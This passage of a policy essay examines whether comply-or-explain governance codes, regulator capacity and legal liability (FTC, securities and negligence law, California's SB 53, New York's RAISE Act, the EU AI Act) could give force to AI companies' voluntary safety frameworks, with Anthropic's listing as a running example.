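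Public investors can't choose most of the board either. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the elections for the rest. Under Nasdaq's rules this makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from some governance requirements, including having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is also the chair of the board and the chief executive's sister.

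In an ordinary company this would be close to Sarkar's worst case for explanations, because shareholders who recognised a bad explanation would still lose every vote. But that argument assumes that the promise is meant to protect shareholders. With AI safety, they may want the company to break it. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he delays a model and the shares fall, investors can't remove him for it.

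They also can't remove him for releasing it too early. The founders' control shields them from investors in both cases, so the value of the promise depends on the founders and the trust. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent, to have no financial interest in the company and to have expertise in fields including AI safety, so in principle they could judge explanations better than most fund managers. thezvi is doubtful because he reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support, and he thinks the trust looks better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

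Investors can still lower the share price by selling, which gives the founders a strong reason to care what they think. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options. At the offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. Whether this makes the founders more careful depends on whether investors would sell after a broken safety promise or after a delayed model.

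The prospect of costlier fundraising matters less for now, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then received about $79 billion from the offering. The pressure is greater over a longer period. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet those commitments, and it told investors that its revenue depends on new models.

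It is also unclear which investors would judge the explanations. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and most of them will have too little at stake to study a safety framework. Google and Amazon have the technical staff to study one, and each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. But they also do business with Anthropic and build competing models, and thezvi notes that they hold non-voting Class N shares.

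### Harm to other people

Even attentive investors with full voting rights would be imperfect judges of AI safety, because shareholders lose money when a company harms itself, whereas safety commitments mainly protect other people.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $100 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, to society. But suppose the company would bear only $5 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguard is then worth $50 million to its shareholders, half of what it costs. An investor who understood the risk perfectly would want the company to save the money. The safeguard would benefit shareholders only if the company expected to bear more than $10 billion of the damage, or a fifth of the total.

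Better disclosure doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, since investors who learn that a safeguard mainly benefits other people may press the company to drop it. Under a governance code, the interests of investors and of the people the code protects are much closer. If a chief executive with too much power enriches himself, the shareholders reading the explanation usually bear the loss.

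The gap is widest for the most severe risks. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so damage beyond the value of the company falls on others. Insurance may not cover it either. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. If AI killed everyone, thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, so their relative prices wouldn't reflect it.

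For some harms, investors' interests overlap with the public's. If a model leaks a business customer's files, the customer may leave and the developer's share price may fall. Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy systems. This is plausible for faults that customers can see, but less plausible when a model helps a stranger with a weapon, because the paying customers might never notice.

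Large pension funds may have a broader interest than other shareholders because they own part of almost every listed company. If an AI accident damaged banks and hospitals, a fund that owned shares in them would bear some of the cost the AI company escaped. It would also own shares in several competing AI developers, so it would gain little if one took customers from another by weakening its safeguards. Such a fund has a financial reason to ask all the developers for the same safeguards. At Anthropic, though, four people could outvote a pension fund, and the fund's accounts would still leave out harm to people whose losses don't affect share prices.

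## Whether legal tradition and regulator capacity decide the outcome

If investors don't challenge weak explanations, only the courts and the regulator can. Legal tradition affects what the courts can do, and capacity affects what the regulator can do. Countries usually differ in both, and in who owns their companies, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. Britain and Germany make a useful first comparison because both are rich and have capable public officials, but they differ in legal tradition. Britain has common law, which judges develop case by case, while Germany has civil law, which relies on detailed statutes.

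### British and German explanations

Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (*Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’*, 2009) examined the 2006 compliance statements of 130 of the largest listed companies in Britain and 130 in Germany. Three companies had no usable statement, leaving 129 British and 128 German companies. Together they reported 708 departures from their national codes, about 80% of them in Germany.

In Britain, 52% of the companies followed every provision, compared with 14% in Germany. The average British company reported 1.1 departures and the average German one 4.4. Some of that gap comes from the length of the codes, because the German code had 82 provisions and the British one 48. The average British company departed from about 2.2% of the provisions and the average German company from about 5.4%, roughly two and a half times the British rate.

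The reasons differed more than the rates did.

| What the company published | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The departure, with no reason | 15% | 39% |
| What it did instead, with no reason | 17% | 8% |
| An empty reason | 9% | 9% |
| An objection to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
| A reason based on its own situation | 52% | 22% |
| Other or unclear | 1% | 3% |

An empty reason looks like an explanation but contains no information. CeWe Color, a German company, for example, said it departed from a provision to maintain its existing practice. British companies more often described a particular and temporary problem, such as a board that had become unbalanced when a director left early. They gave this kind of explanation for 11 of their 26 departures from the provision on board independence.

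Objections to the provision itself are harder to assess. The option to depart is meant for companies that a provision doesn't fit, not for those that think it is wrong. Fresenius, for example, argued that publishing each manager's pay would limit its ability to vary pay by performance. Such objections can help a code's drafters find their mistakes. British companies persistently let the chair sit on the pay committee, contrary to the code, and the drafters eventually changed it. But more than half of the German objections concerned three provisions, and two of these affected directors' own finances, one on publishing individual pay and the other on making directors bear part of the cost of claims under their liability insurance.

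The two samples differ in more than legal tradition, so they don't show that common law produces better explanations. German law required companies to say which provisions they departed from but not why, and the request for reasons was itself only a provision of the code. The German code dated from 2002, so companies had used it for about four years, while British companies had used theirs for fourteen. The German companies were also much smaller, with the smallest worth about €50 million, compared with about €3 billion for the smallest in Britain.

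The German figures by company size suggest that legal tradition explains less than it first seems to. Among the 30 companies in the main German index, 11% of the entries gave no reason for the departure. The share was 41% among medium-sized companies and 46% among small ones, although all were subject to the same statute and code. One large company, Henkel, attributed fifteen departures to its unusual legal form. Without those, the figure for the largest companies is 14%, about the same as for the British sample as a whole. That figure rests on only nine cases out of 65, so the match could be partly luck.

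Seidl and colleagues suggest that the largest German companies attract more public scrutiny, while many smaller ones have a dominant shareholder, often a family, who may prefer privacy. If so, the difference between large and small German companies has more to do with scrutiny and ownership than with law. There is still a gap between the largest companies in each country, with 67% of the 30 largest British companies complying fully, compared with 40% of the 30 largest German ones. Legal tradition could explain part of that gap, but so could the age of the code.

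### Why companies said they conformed

*Flexible or Not?* (Sanderson, Seidl and colleagues, 2010) draws on 48 interviews from 2006 and 2007. Most of the British interviewees were company secretaries, who handle governance for the board, and most of the German ones were in-house lawyers.

British interviewees mostly saw the code as a record of what good companies already did. Several said the people who wrote it were easy to reach and listened to business. German interviewees, particularly at smaller companies, were more likely to see their code as something a government commission had imposed on them. One called it a "bureaucratic monster", though he thought it was a good explanation of German boards for foreigners. Another said his company had rejected the whole code without assessing how far it complied, because parliament should either pass a law or leave companies alone. Between five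 and ten small German companies declared that they followed none of the code, which German law allowed.

Legal tradition seems to matter because it shapes the kind of rules people are used to. People used to detailed statutes may see little point in a rule they can decline to follow, whereas the City of London had decades of experience with rules that had no statute behind them. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that companies conform when they feel ownership of the code, when someone with an interest is monitoring them, and when they are used to this kind of regulation, and did not include courts among these conditions.

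Many of the British interviewees also felt they had little choice. "You will bloody comply because you will be out there being shot at," one said. However, one investor recalled his surprise at a meeting where directors insisted they had to get rid of good colleagues who had served for nine years and so no longer counted as independent under the code. The investors told them to keep the good ones and explain, but the directors refused to believe it. Another interviewee complained that the auditors worked from a checklist and wrote "breach" beside any departure. Box-ticking may therefore come partly from auditors and directors' own fears, as well as from investors.

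The interviews don't show how common these views were, because the researchers report what "many" or "several" people said and give few counts. The interviewees also write or approve these statements, so they have some reason to describe their compliance as sincere.

The dispute over executive pay in Germany gives firmer evidence because it ended in a change of law. More than half of the German companies in the earlier study did not follow the provision on publishing each executive's pay. According to an interviewee, the minister said she would legislate if companies still didn't comply after one more year. Many still refused, and she legislated. Another interviewee said his company published the figures only when the recommendation became law.

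This counts against the view that a credible threat of regulation is enough. The German government had said clearly what it wanted and could pass and enforce the law, yet many companies waited for the statute. Free-riding is one possible reason. A single company that published its pay could hardly have prevented the law, so it would have given up its privacy early for almost no benefit. The episode also shows that a code carries less risk in a country like Germany, because when companies ignored an important provision, the state could replace it with a law that they obeyed.

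### Turkey, India and Colombia

Other governments have less to fall back on. *Can Corporate Governance Codes Be Effective in Emerging Markets?* (Kossov, 2013) compared three countries using official data and interviews with regulators, companies and others in each market. Kossov worked at the OECD but wrote in a personal capacity.

| | Turkey | India | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of code? | Comply or explain, from 2003 | A voluntary code in 1998, then mostly binding listing rules | Comply or explain, from 2007 |
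| Who enforced it? | The securities regulator | The securities regulator, relying on two stock exchanges | The financial regulator and, to some extent, pension funds |
| Who controlled the companies? | Mostly families | Families and the state | Large shareholders, with pension funds as the main minority owners |
| How much compliance? | 77% to 89% on some provisions but 18% on independent directors (2007) | About 95% of companies, on paper | 48% of provisions in 2007 and 61% in 2011 |
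| What changed afterwards? | Most of the code became binding from 2011 | Many provisions moved into company law in 2013 | Explanations became compulsory in 2011 |

Turkish investors were unlikely to scrutinize and challenge companies' explanations. On average, the controlling shareholder owned more than half of a listed company. Foreigners held most of the remaining shares but kept them for only about thirteen months. Domestic investors kept theirs for 46 days, which gave them little reason to read a governance statement. Newspapers did not provide that scrutiny either, because the groups that owned much of the media also controlled large listed companies.

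The Capital Markets Board, Turkey's securities regulator, therefore monitored companies' statements itself. It recruited specialists from among the top scorers in the civil service examination and assigned each of them up to ten companies. The specialists contacted companies whose statements were inconsistent or poorly explained, and the board could fine those that ignored its warnings. Most fines reportedly concerned missing or misleading disclosure. This is closer to Sarkar's model, in which an official judges the explanation, than to the British system.

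Compliance depended heavily on what a provision recommended. By 2007, 89% of companies had an investor section on their websites and 77% had the recommended risk controls, but only 18% had enough independent directors. Families accepted the provisions that required little sacrifice and resisted the one that would have put outsiders on their boards. Some companies described their independent directors as "consultant-directors".

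Even an able regulator that read the explanations could not get controlling families to accept independent directors while they could still refuse. In 2011 the regulator made most of the code binding, first for the 30 largest companies and less than three months later for nearly all of them. The largest also had to submit their candidates for independent director to the regulator for approval. Kossov counts the code as a success because the regulator had always meant it as preparation for binding rules. That is a fair assessment of the regulator's plan, and it supports Wildeford's argument that voluntary practice can lead to workable law.

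In 1998, an Indian business association published a code that borrowed heavily from the Cadbury Report. Companies largely ignored it because neither the law nor the listing rules supported it. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) then added a mostly binding set of provisions, Clause 49, to the stock exchanges' listing agreement.

Nearly every company soon reported compliance, and some practices improved. By 2007, for example, all of the 350 largest companies on the Bombay exchange had the required share of independent members on their audit committees. But Satyam, which followed Clause 49 and had won two governance awards, turned out to have overstated its assets by about $1.5 billion. In a later survey, only about 38% of directors thought that Clause 49 had significantly improved Indian governance. Sarkar also found a gap between compliance with the letter of the rules and compliance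 with their spirit among large Indian companies.

SEBI could not check whether the reports were accurate. It told Kossov that it lacked the staff and money to cover the more than 6,000 companies on Indian exchanges. At the Turkish ratio of one specialist to ten companies, it would have needed about 600 specialists, or perhaps half as many if it had ignored companies whose shares rarely traded. It left the monitoring to two exchanges that competed for listing fees and would lose income by expelling a company. No company lost its listing purely for breaking Clause 49.

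The courts made this worse. SEBI could impose fines, but if a company didn't pay, the case joined a backlog of up to 27 million others and could take more than ten years. In 2013 SEBI had about 1,200 unpaid fines. If a company is certain to lose in court but can earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, a fine of 100 paid in ten years costs it only about 39 today. If the chance that SEBI catches it and brings the case is 20%, the expected cost falls to about 8, so breaking the rule is worthwhile for any gain above that.

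Politics also limited SEBI's powers. When SEBI threatened in 2007 to delist the state oil company ONGC for repeatedly breaking Clause 49, the petroleum ministry intervened and the proceedings stopped. The ministry responsible for company law also issued its own governance standards, which left companies unsure whose to follow. SEBI did better when a company needed its approval. In 2007 it delayed the stock market listings of two state companies, Oil India and NHPC, because they had too few independent directors.

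Colombia's regulator instead gave investors a reason to read companies' governance codes. In 2001 it barred pension funds from investing in issuers without one, though each company could write its own. Companies with codes soon accounted for more than 91% of securities offerings, but the codes were hard to compare because every one was different.

The national code of 2007 solved that problem with 41 recommendations and a standard questionnaire of 79 questions. The regulator published the results each year, met companies individually, and told pension funds to consider compliance when investing. Most funds had a way to do this by 2008. The funds rarely questioned companies about their answers, but they used the reports to choose investments and decide how to vote.

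Average compliance then rose by more than 13 percentage points in four years. The figures come from companies' own unaudited answers, and Kossov had no comparison group of companies outside the code. Until 2011, a Colombian company could report a departure from the code without giving a reason, and most of the improvement came before then, including six points between 2009 and 2010. If the code caused the improvement, companies were probably responding to a public, comparable record of their practices, since most of them did not yet have to explain departures.

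### What the three countries have in common

India is the only common-law country of the three, and its rules worked worst. Turkey and Colombia have civil law, and their regulators got more out of their codes. Three countries cannot settle the question, but these results suggest that common law is not a necessary condition, and it did little for India's regulator, SEBI.

Regulator capacity fits the pattern better. The Turkish and Colombian regulators had adequate budgets, the respect of companies and clear responsibility for the code, while India's SEBI had a rival ministry and too few staff. Even when rules are binding, it can be hard to check whether companies follow them in substance. Kar, whom Kossov cites, found that most Indian directors who met the formal definition of independence had some moral or other link to the controlling shareholder.

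This comparison has limits. India had about fifteen times as many listed companies as Turkey, so any regulator would have struggled there. Kossov measured each code partly against its own aims, so Turkey could count as a success for replacing its code and Colombia for keeping one. Some of her interviewees had helped write the codes. Her account stops in 2013, too early to show whether Turkey's binding rules produced directors who challenge families or only ones who satisfy the regulator.

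Colombia also shows that capacity can differ between agencies in the same country. Blackman and colleagues found that its environmental officials' voluntary agreements achieved little extra pollution control, but its financial regulator oversaw a better-organised market and had a budget of $73.5 million in 2012. A country's level of development is therefore at best a rough guide to whether it can run a particular code.

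### A code that almost nobody applied

Romania is a test case because it has a corporate governance code and a legal duty to comply or explain, but little enforcement. Albu and Girbina (2015), in *Compliance with corporate governance codes in emerging economies*, studied all 67 non-financial companies in the two main tiers of the Bucharest Stock Exchange in 2010 and 2011.

The exchange issued its first code in 2001, and only one company ever applied it. To apply it, a company had to write every provision into its own statutes, which removed the flexibility that was supposed to make the code attractive. A second code appeared in 2008, and companies began reporting against it in 2010, using a standard form with 51 questions. This looks much like the Colombian system. The exchange checked that each company published the form, but not whether the answers contained useful information.

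Some companies were also confused about what was optional. A government ordinance required certain companies to have an audit committee, while the code recommended one on a comply-or-explain basis. A number of companies explained why they had no committee even though the law required one. Albu and Girbina concluded that companies could give general explanations and go unpunished for non-compliance because enforcement was weak and readers were undemanding. Larger companies with larger boards had better practices, as in Germany, though the sample was too small for advanced statistical tests.

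As an EU member, Romania had adopted the same rules on governance statements as richer members, so the text of the rules does not explain the difference. Other members also had trouble. Albu and Girbina cite a 2009 European Commission study that rated only 39% of explanations across member states as sufficiently informative. They also report that the Spanish regulator found no significant improvement in explanations outside the country's main share index, while the Portuguese regulator reported good results from enforcement. Both countries have civil law. The Portuguese regulator was assessing its own enforcement, so its result needs some caution, but it is consistent with the Turkish case.

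### Powers on paper and people to use them

Securities lawyers have long disputed whether to rely on private or public enforcement. Supporters of private enforcement want strong disclosure duties and the right for investors to sue when false statements lose them money, while supporters of public enforcement want a regulator that investigates and punishes. *What Works in Securities Laws?*, a cross-country study, found more support for disclosure and liability rules than for regulators. It scored public enforcement largely on the regulator's independence and formal powers.

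India shows what a score based only on legal powers can miss. SEBI could impose fines and order delistings, so it would score reasonably well. But suppose two regulators have identical powers, and one has a specialist for every ten companies while the other has one for every 500. If each specialist works 220 days a year, the first regulator can spend 22 days on each company and the second less than half a day, yet both would get the same score. If many countries resemble the second regulator, public enforcement will seem to make little difference, even though a regulator with enough staff might have made a substantial one.

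Counting staff and budgets corrects for this, but a big budget may be a result of a successful market as well as a cause of it, because large stock markets can pay for large regulators through fees. Staff may also spend their time investigating insider trading and never read governance statements. Counting only the officials who read explanations would make Britain look weak, since the FRC reads only a sample of governance statements each year. Britain gets by because investors, auditors and directors' own habits also help make the code work. Regulator capacity probably matters most where these are missing, as they were in Turkey.

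Private lawsuits are a weak alternative to a regulator where courts are slow. An Indian investor who sued over a false statement would have faced the same court delays as SEBI. A regulator can avoid some of those delays by acting without going to court, as Turkey's did when its specialists telephoned or wrote to a company about a bad explanation, and as SEBI did when it held up a listing. In a country with quick courts and active investors, private lawsuits might deter false statements with little help from a regulator. The two sides of the dispute could therefore both be right about different countries, and an average across many countries would not show this.

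A country's legal tradition is a poor guide to how long its courts take to collect a fine, how many people its regulator employs or whether a ministry can stop a case. Britain and India both have common law but differ widely on these measures. This may be one reason the 41-country study of board reforms found similar gains in common-law and civil-law countries. Legal tradition still affects which provisions fit a country's boards and how seriously companies take a rule that isn't a law, but a government can deal with both by adapting the code and consulting companies about it.

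### Who could judge an AI company's explanation

The German interviews suggest that companies follow rules they helped to write. If so, AI companies should follow rules they wrote alone even more faithfully, yet Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause. British companies, by contrast, could influence their code but could not rewrite it.

A public body policing safety frameworks would need to be able to judge a company's explanation and act on it. Suppose a company replaces a promised test for biological weapons risk with a cheaper one and says the new test is just as good. To judge that claim, the body would need staff who understand both tests and enough access to the model to run them. To act on a bad explanation, it would need the legal power to demand changes, impose a penalty or stop a release.

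Governments have tended to put these abilities in different places. The UK AI Security Institute specialises in testing advanced models, so it is probably well suited to judging the explanation. But the government created it as a research body, without the power to compel a company to hand over a model or to punish one that refuses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is in a similar position because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and measurements but does not regulate companies. The EU's AI Office is backed by legal powers, because the AI Act allows the European Commission to request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. It could act on a poor explanation, but India's experience suggests that such powers have little effect without the staff to use them.

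A frontier AI regulator would have an easier task than SEBI in one way, because it would have fewer companies to check. METR counted only twelve published frameworks, so the regulator could examine every company closely, as the Turkish board did, instead of relying on a sample or on companies' own forms. But each examination would take far more expertise. The Turkish regulator could attract top candidates because it was one of the most sought-after employers in the country, whereas a government would have to compete for AI researchers with the companies it is supposed to check.

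A regulator could also copy Colombia's questionnaire at fairly low cost. AI safety frameworks today resemble the Colombian codes before 2007, when every company wrote its own and outsiders struggled to compare them. The regulator might ask every company the same questions, including which promised tests it ran on its latest model, which it skipped and when it made the decision. Even if companies gave no reasons, journalists, customers and rival developers could compare their answers from one model to the next. Somebody would have to check the answers, though, or the forms could become as uninformative as Romania's.

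A regulator has more power over a company that still needs its approval. SEBI had more success with companies waiting to list than with those already listed, because it could delay a listing without going to court, and the delay cost the company money. A regulator that had to approve AI models before release would have the same advantage. One that can only fine a company afterwards has to find the breach, prove it and defend the fine on appeal, and by then the company may have released several newer models.

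Regulators also need political support. The Indian petroleum ministry protected ONGC because the state owned it, and a government that sees its AI companies as national assets has a similar reason to intervene on their behalf. A testing institute without legal powers is even more vulnerable because it depends on companies for access. If it publicly calls a company's explanation poor, the company can decline to share its next model.

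## Whether liability can give a voluntary promise force

Courts can hold a company to its promise without officials having to read every explanation. But breaking a promise is not in itself illegal, so a court can act only if a law requires the company to keep the promise or penalizes it for lying about whether it did. Germany's governance code relies on a law of the second kind, and German judges have worked out in some detail how much force that law gives the code.

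### Germany's declaration of conformity

Section 161 of the German Stock Corporation Act requires both boards of a listed company to declare every year that the company has followed and is following the recommendations of the German corporate governance code, or to state which ones it is not applying and why. The company must keep the declaration on its website, according to the English text in *Declarations of compliance*, a page run by the Regierungskommission Deutscher Corporate Governance Kodex, the government commission that writes the code. The 2002 bill in the German parliament described the declaration as one in which companies must profess whether they observe the code. Parliament made reasons compulsory in 2009.

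Haar recalls in *Shareholder Wealth vs. Stakeholder interests* that Gerhard Cromme, the first chairman of the commission for Germany's corporate governance code, predicted that capital markets would punish companies that did not follow it. In February 2009 the Federal Court of Justice added a legal penalty in a case that the media entrepreneur Leo Kirch brought against Deutsche Bank. The bank had declared that it followed the code, which recommends that the supervisory board tell shareholders about its members' conflicts of interest. But the board's report did not mention that its chairman had a conflict because of his legal dispute with Kirch. The court annulled the shareholders' votes to discharge the directors, and it confirmed its approach in another case that September.

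Discharge is the annual vote in which shareholders approve the boards' conduct. According to Rödl & Partner (2026), it is mainly symbolic, because it does not prevent a German stock corporation from claiming damages from its directors later. Losing it looks bad and can determine whether a supervisory board member is re-elected. An annulment therefore causes the directors some embarrassment, but nobody receives compensation.

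In October 2018 the same court refused to annul a board election on similar grounds. *BB-Rechtsprechungsreport zur Hauptversammlung 2018/2019* (Binder, 2020) describes the case. A supervisory board had nominated a man who already chaired three other supervisory boards, sat on a fourth and chaired the board of a Swiss company. The code recommended a limit on such posts, and the company's declaration disclosed no departure from it. He won the seat against a rival candidate.

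The judges held that his election was valid even if the declaration was wrong. Following the code is voluntary, they reasoned, and its recommendations would acquire almost the force of law if any failure to update a declaration could undo an election. They also held that the declaration exists to inform investors, not to guide voters at a meeting, and that it says too little about individuals to help anyone choose between candidates. (The case went back to a lower court on a different point, which was whether the votes of shareholders who had registered late had decided the result.)

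Binder welcomes the outcome, because annulling an election means treating the director as if he had never held the seat, which could have far-reaching consequences for the company. But she doubts the court's view that the company had to correct its declaration only after he accepted the post. The declaration also covers what the company intends to do, and the board abandoned that intention when it nominated him. She advises boards to publish the correction when they make the nomination. She also notes that the ruling leaves the discharge cases intact, so shareholders can still challenge a discharge vote over a serious breach.

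German law therefore gives force to the declaration but very little to the code itself. A company can lawfully have an overcommitted director if it discloses this in a few lines of its declaration, which is also the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit.

Liability does not improve the explanations companies give for departing from a code. A shareholder cannot sue over a standard explanation if it is true. Seventy-eight of the 80 companies in Germany's two main share indices had issued comply-or-explain declarations by early 2011, and 23 of these gave reasons for not fully following a recommendation to cap severance pay. Haar found that several of the largest companies, including Adidas, SAP and Henkel, gave much the same reasons, such as the limited length of managers' contracts, which legal writers already regarded as acceptable. She thinks that large companies copy one another because they don't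 know which reasons the public will accept.

Haar also describes a court ruling that influenced companies' conduct more directly. In 2004 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against share options for supervisory board members, partly because the options would give them the same incentives as the managers they were supposed to monitor. The code recommended performance-related pay for those members, and compliance with that recommendation dropped in 2006. By 2011 only 68% of the companies in the DAX, Germany's leading index, followed it. Haar concludes that the law, not the capital market, determined what companies did. The ruling applied to the pay itself, so it left companies much less discretion than a duty to describe that pay accurately would.

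### Misleading customers

No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to declare each year whether they have kept their voluntary commitments. Anyone who wants to enforce a commitment has to use a law written for another purpose. The most flexible is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can sue under this part of the act, but state attorneys general, and in many states consumers, can use similar state laws.

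Privacy policies are a useful precedent. In the late 1990s few American websites had a legal duty to publish one, but the FTC treated breaking a published policy as deceptive. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. If a company says it tests every model for biological weapons risk before release, and then releases one it never tested, the statement is false and the FTC can prove it from the company's own records. If the company says only that it takes safety seriously, the FTC has nothing to check. A promise to delay a model "if the risks are unacceptable" is almost as hard to enforce, because the company decides what is acceptable.

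A company can also withdraw its promise openly before acting, and so avoid deceiving later customers. Withdrawing it quietly is riskier. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme, for renting out customers' details after promising not to and for applying a changed privacy policy to data it had already collected. But those customers had given the company data that the promise protected. A customer who pays for a chatbot has a weaker complaint if the developer drops a test meant to protect strangers. The developer could argue that its customers choose on price and performance, although the FTC presumes that a company's express claims matter to buyers.

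A company may have little money at stake in its first case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main route for obtaining refunds directly from a federal court. A first case therefore often ends with an order to stop, and the company faces large penalties if it breaks that order.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating companies across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. An investigation is not an accusation, and the FTC can close one without bringing a case. Only a formal complaint would show which promises, if any, the agency considers deceptive.

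### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over a false safety promise under the main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5. They must prove that

- the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors;
- it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it;
- they bought or sold shares in reliance on it; and
- they lost money when the truth came out.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can sue without proving that investors relied on a statement or lost money. Buyers in a public offering who sue over false statements in the registration document do not have to prove what the company knew. That rule covers Anthropic's listing documents.

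Vague promises are also hard to enforce through liability. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal inquiry found that he had broken the company's published ethics code. The shares fell and investors sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting the code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the code expressed aspirations and did not claim that everybody at the company was living up to them. A court could well reach the same conclusion about a safety framework full of phrases such as "we aim to".

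Specific claims about the present expose a company to more legal risk. In January 2019 a dam at a Brazilian mine owned by Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC later accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. In AI, the comparable statement would be a company's claim that it had carried out a particular test.

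The Vale case also shows that this kind of liability is based on harm to investors. Two years before the securities settlement, the company had agreed to pay about $7 billion to the state of Minas Gerais for the damage. The settlement was less than 1% of that because it did not cover harm to the people living below the dam.

If a company reserves the right to change its framework, it can argue that no sensible investor would have relied on the framework. American law also gives listed companies some protection for statements about the future that carry meaningful warnings, though not in an initial public offering. Neither defence covers a false account of what the company has already done. But investors can't claim damages if they lost nothing. Suppose a company skips a promised test, releases its model three months early and gains customers. If its shares rise when the omission becomes known,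 the broken promise has made shareholders richer, and the people it put at risk can't sue under securities law.

### Injuring other people

Negligence law covers those people. An injured person must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that its carelessness caused the injury. Courts usually require physical injury or damaged property, and lost income alone is seldom enough.

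Industry practice helps a court decide what reasonable care is. In the classic American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company may therefore look careless if it runs fewer tests than its rivals, but if the whole industry's tests are poor, matching them is not enough of a defense.

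A company's promise carries limited legal weight by itself. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules, but they do not treat the breach alone as negligence. If they did, the company with the strictest rules would face the greatest legal risk. The promise matters more if someone relied on it. For example, if a hospital dropped its own checks because a developer had promised to run them, an injured patient would have a better claim.

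Vagueness is less of an obstacle in a negligence claim because the court asks what a reasonable company would have done, regardless of what this one promised. For the same reason, withdrawing a promise gives a company limited protection. It may even help the injured person, because a company that deletes a test for biological weapons risk from its framework can hardly claim that it had never thought of the danger.

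Causation is the harder problem. Suppose a company skips a test that had a 40% chance of revealing the ability an attacker later used. The victim must usually show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so the claim fails, even though skipping the test made the attack more likely to succeed. The company can also argue that the attacker's crime caused the injury. Ball's scheme for private regulators would end most such claims against certified companies.

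Negligence is still the only one of these three routes that makes a company pay for harm to strangers. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The $100 million safeguard in the earlier example easily passes this test, though shareholders would reject it because most of the damage would fall on other people. If courts made the company pay for all the damage, shareholders would want the safeguard.

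### Laws that make a framework binding

California's SB 53 makes it unnecessary to fit a safety promise into older law. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It places stricter duties on "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its models from theft.

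The company chooses its own promises but is then legally bound to keep them. Since January 2026, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework has faced a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the mistake was honest and reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

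SB 53 is stricter than a comply-or-explain code in one respect, because a company cannot break its framework and then give its reasons. It can still change the framework and explain afterwards, since it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for any material change. On a plain reading, a company could amend its framework on Monday to remove a test, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification four weeks later, too late for the public to object before the release.

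The penalty is also small. For the smallest company subject to the stricter duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations, since one skipped test might count as a single violation or as one for every model released without it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to the California law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, whereas California generally allows 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses published safety policies.

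### Europe's duty to explain

The EU has come closest to applying comply-or-explain to AI. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's. The Code of Practice sets out steps companies can take to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined.

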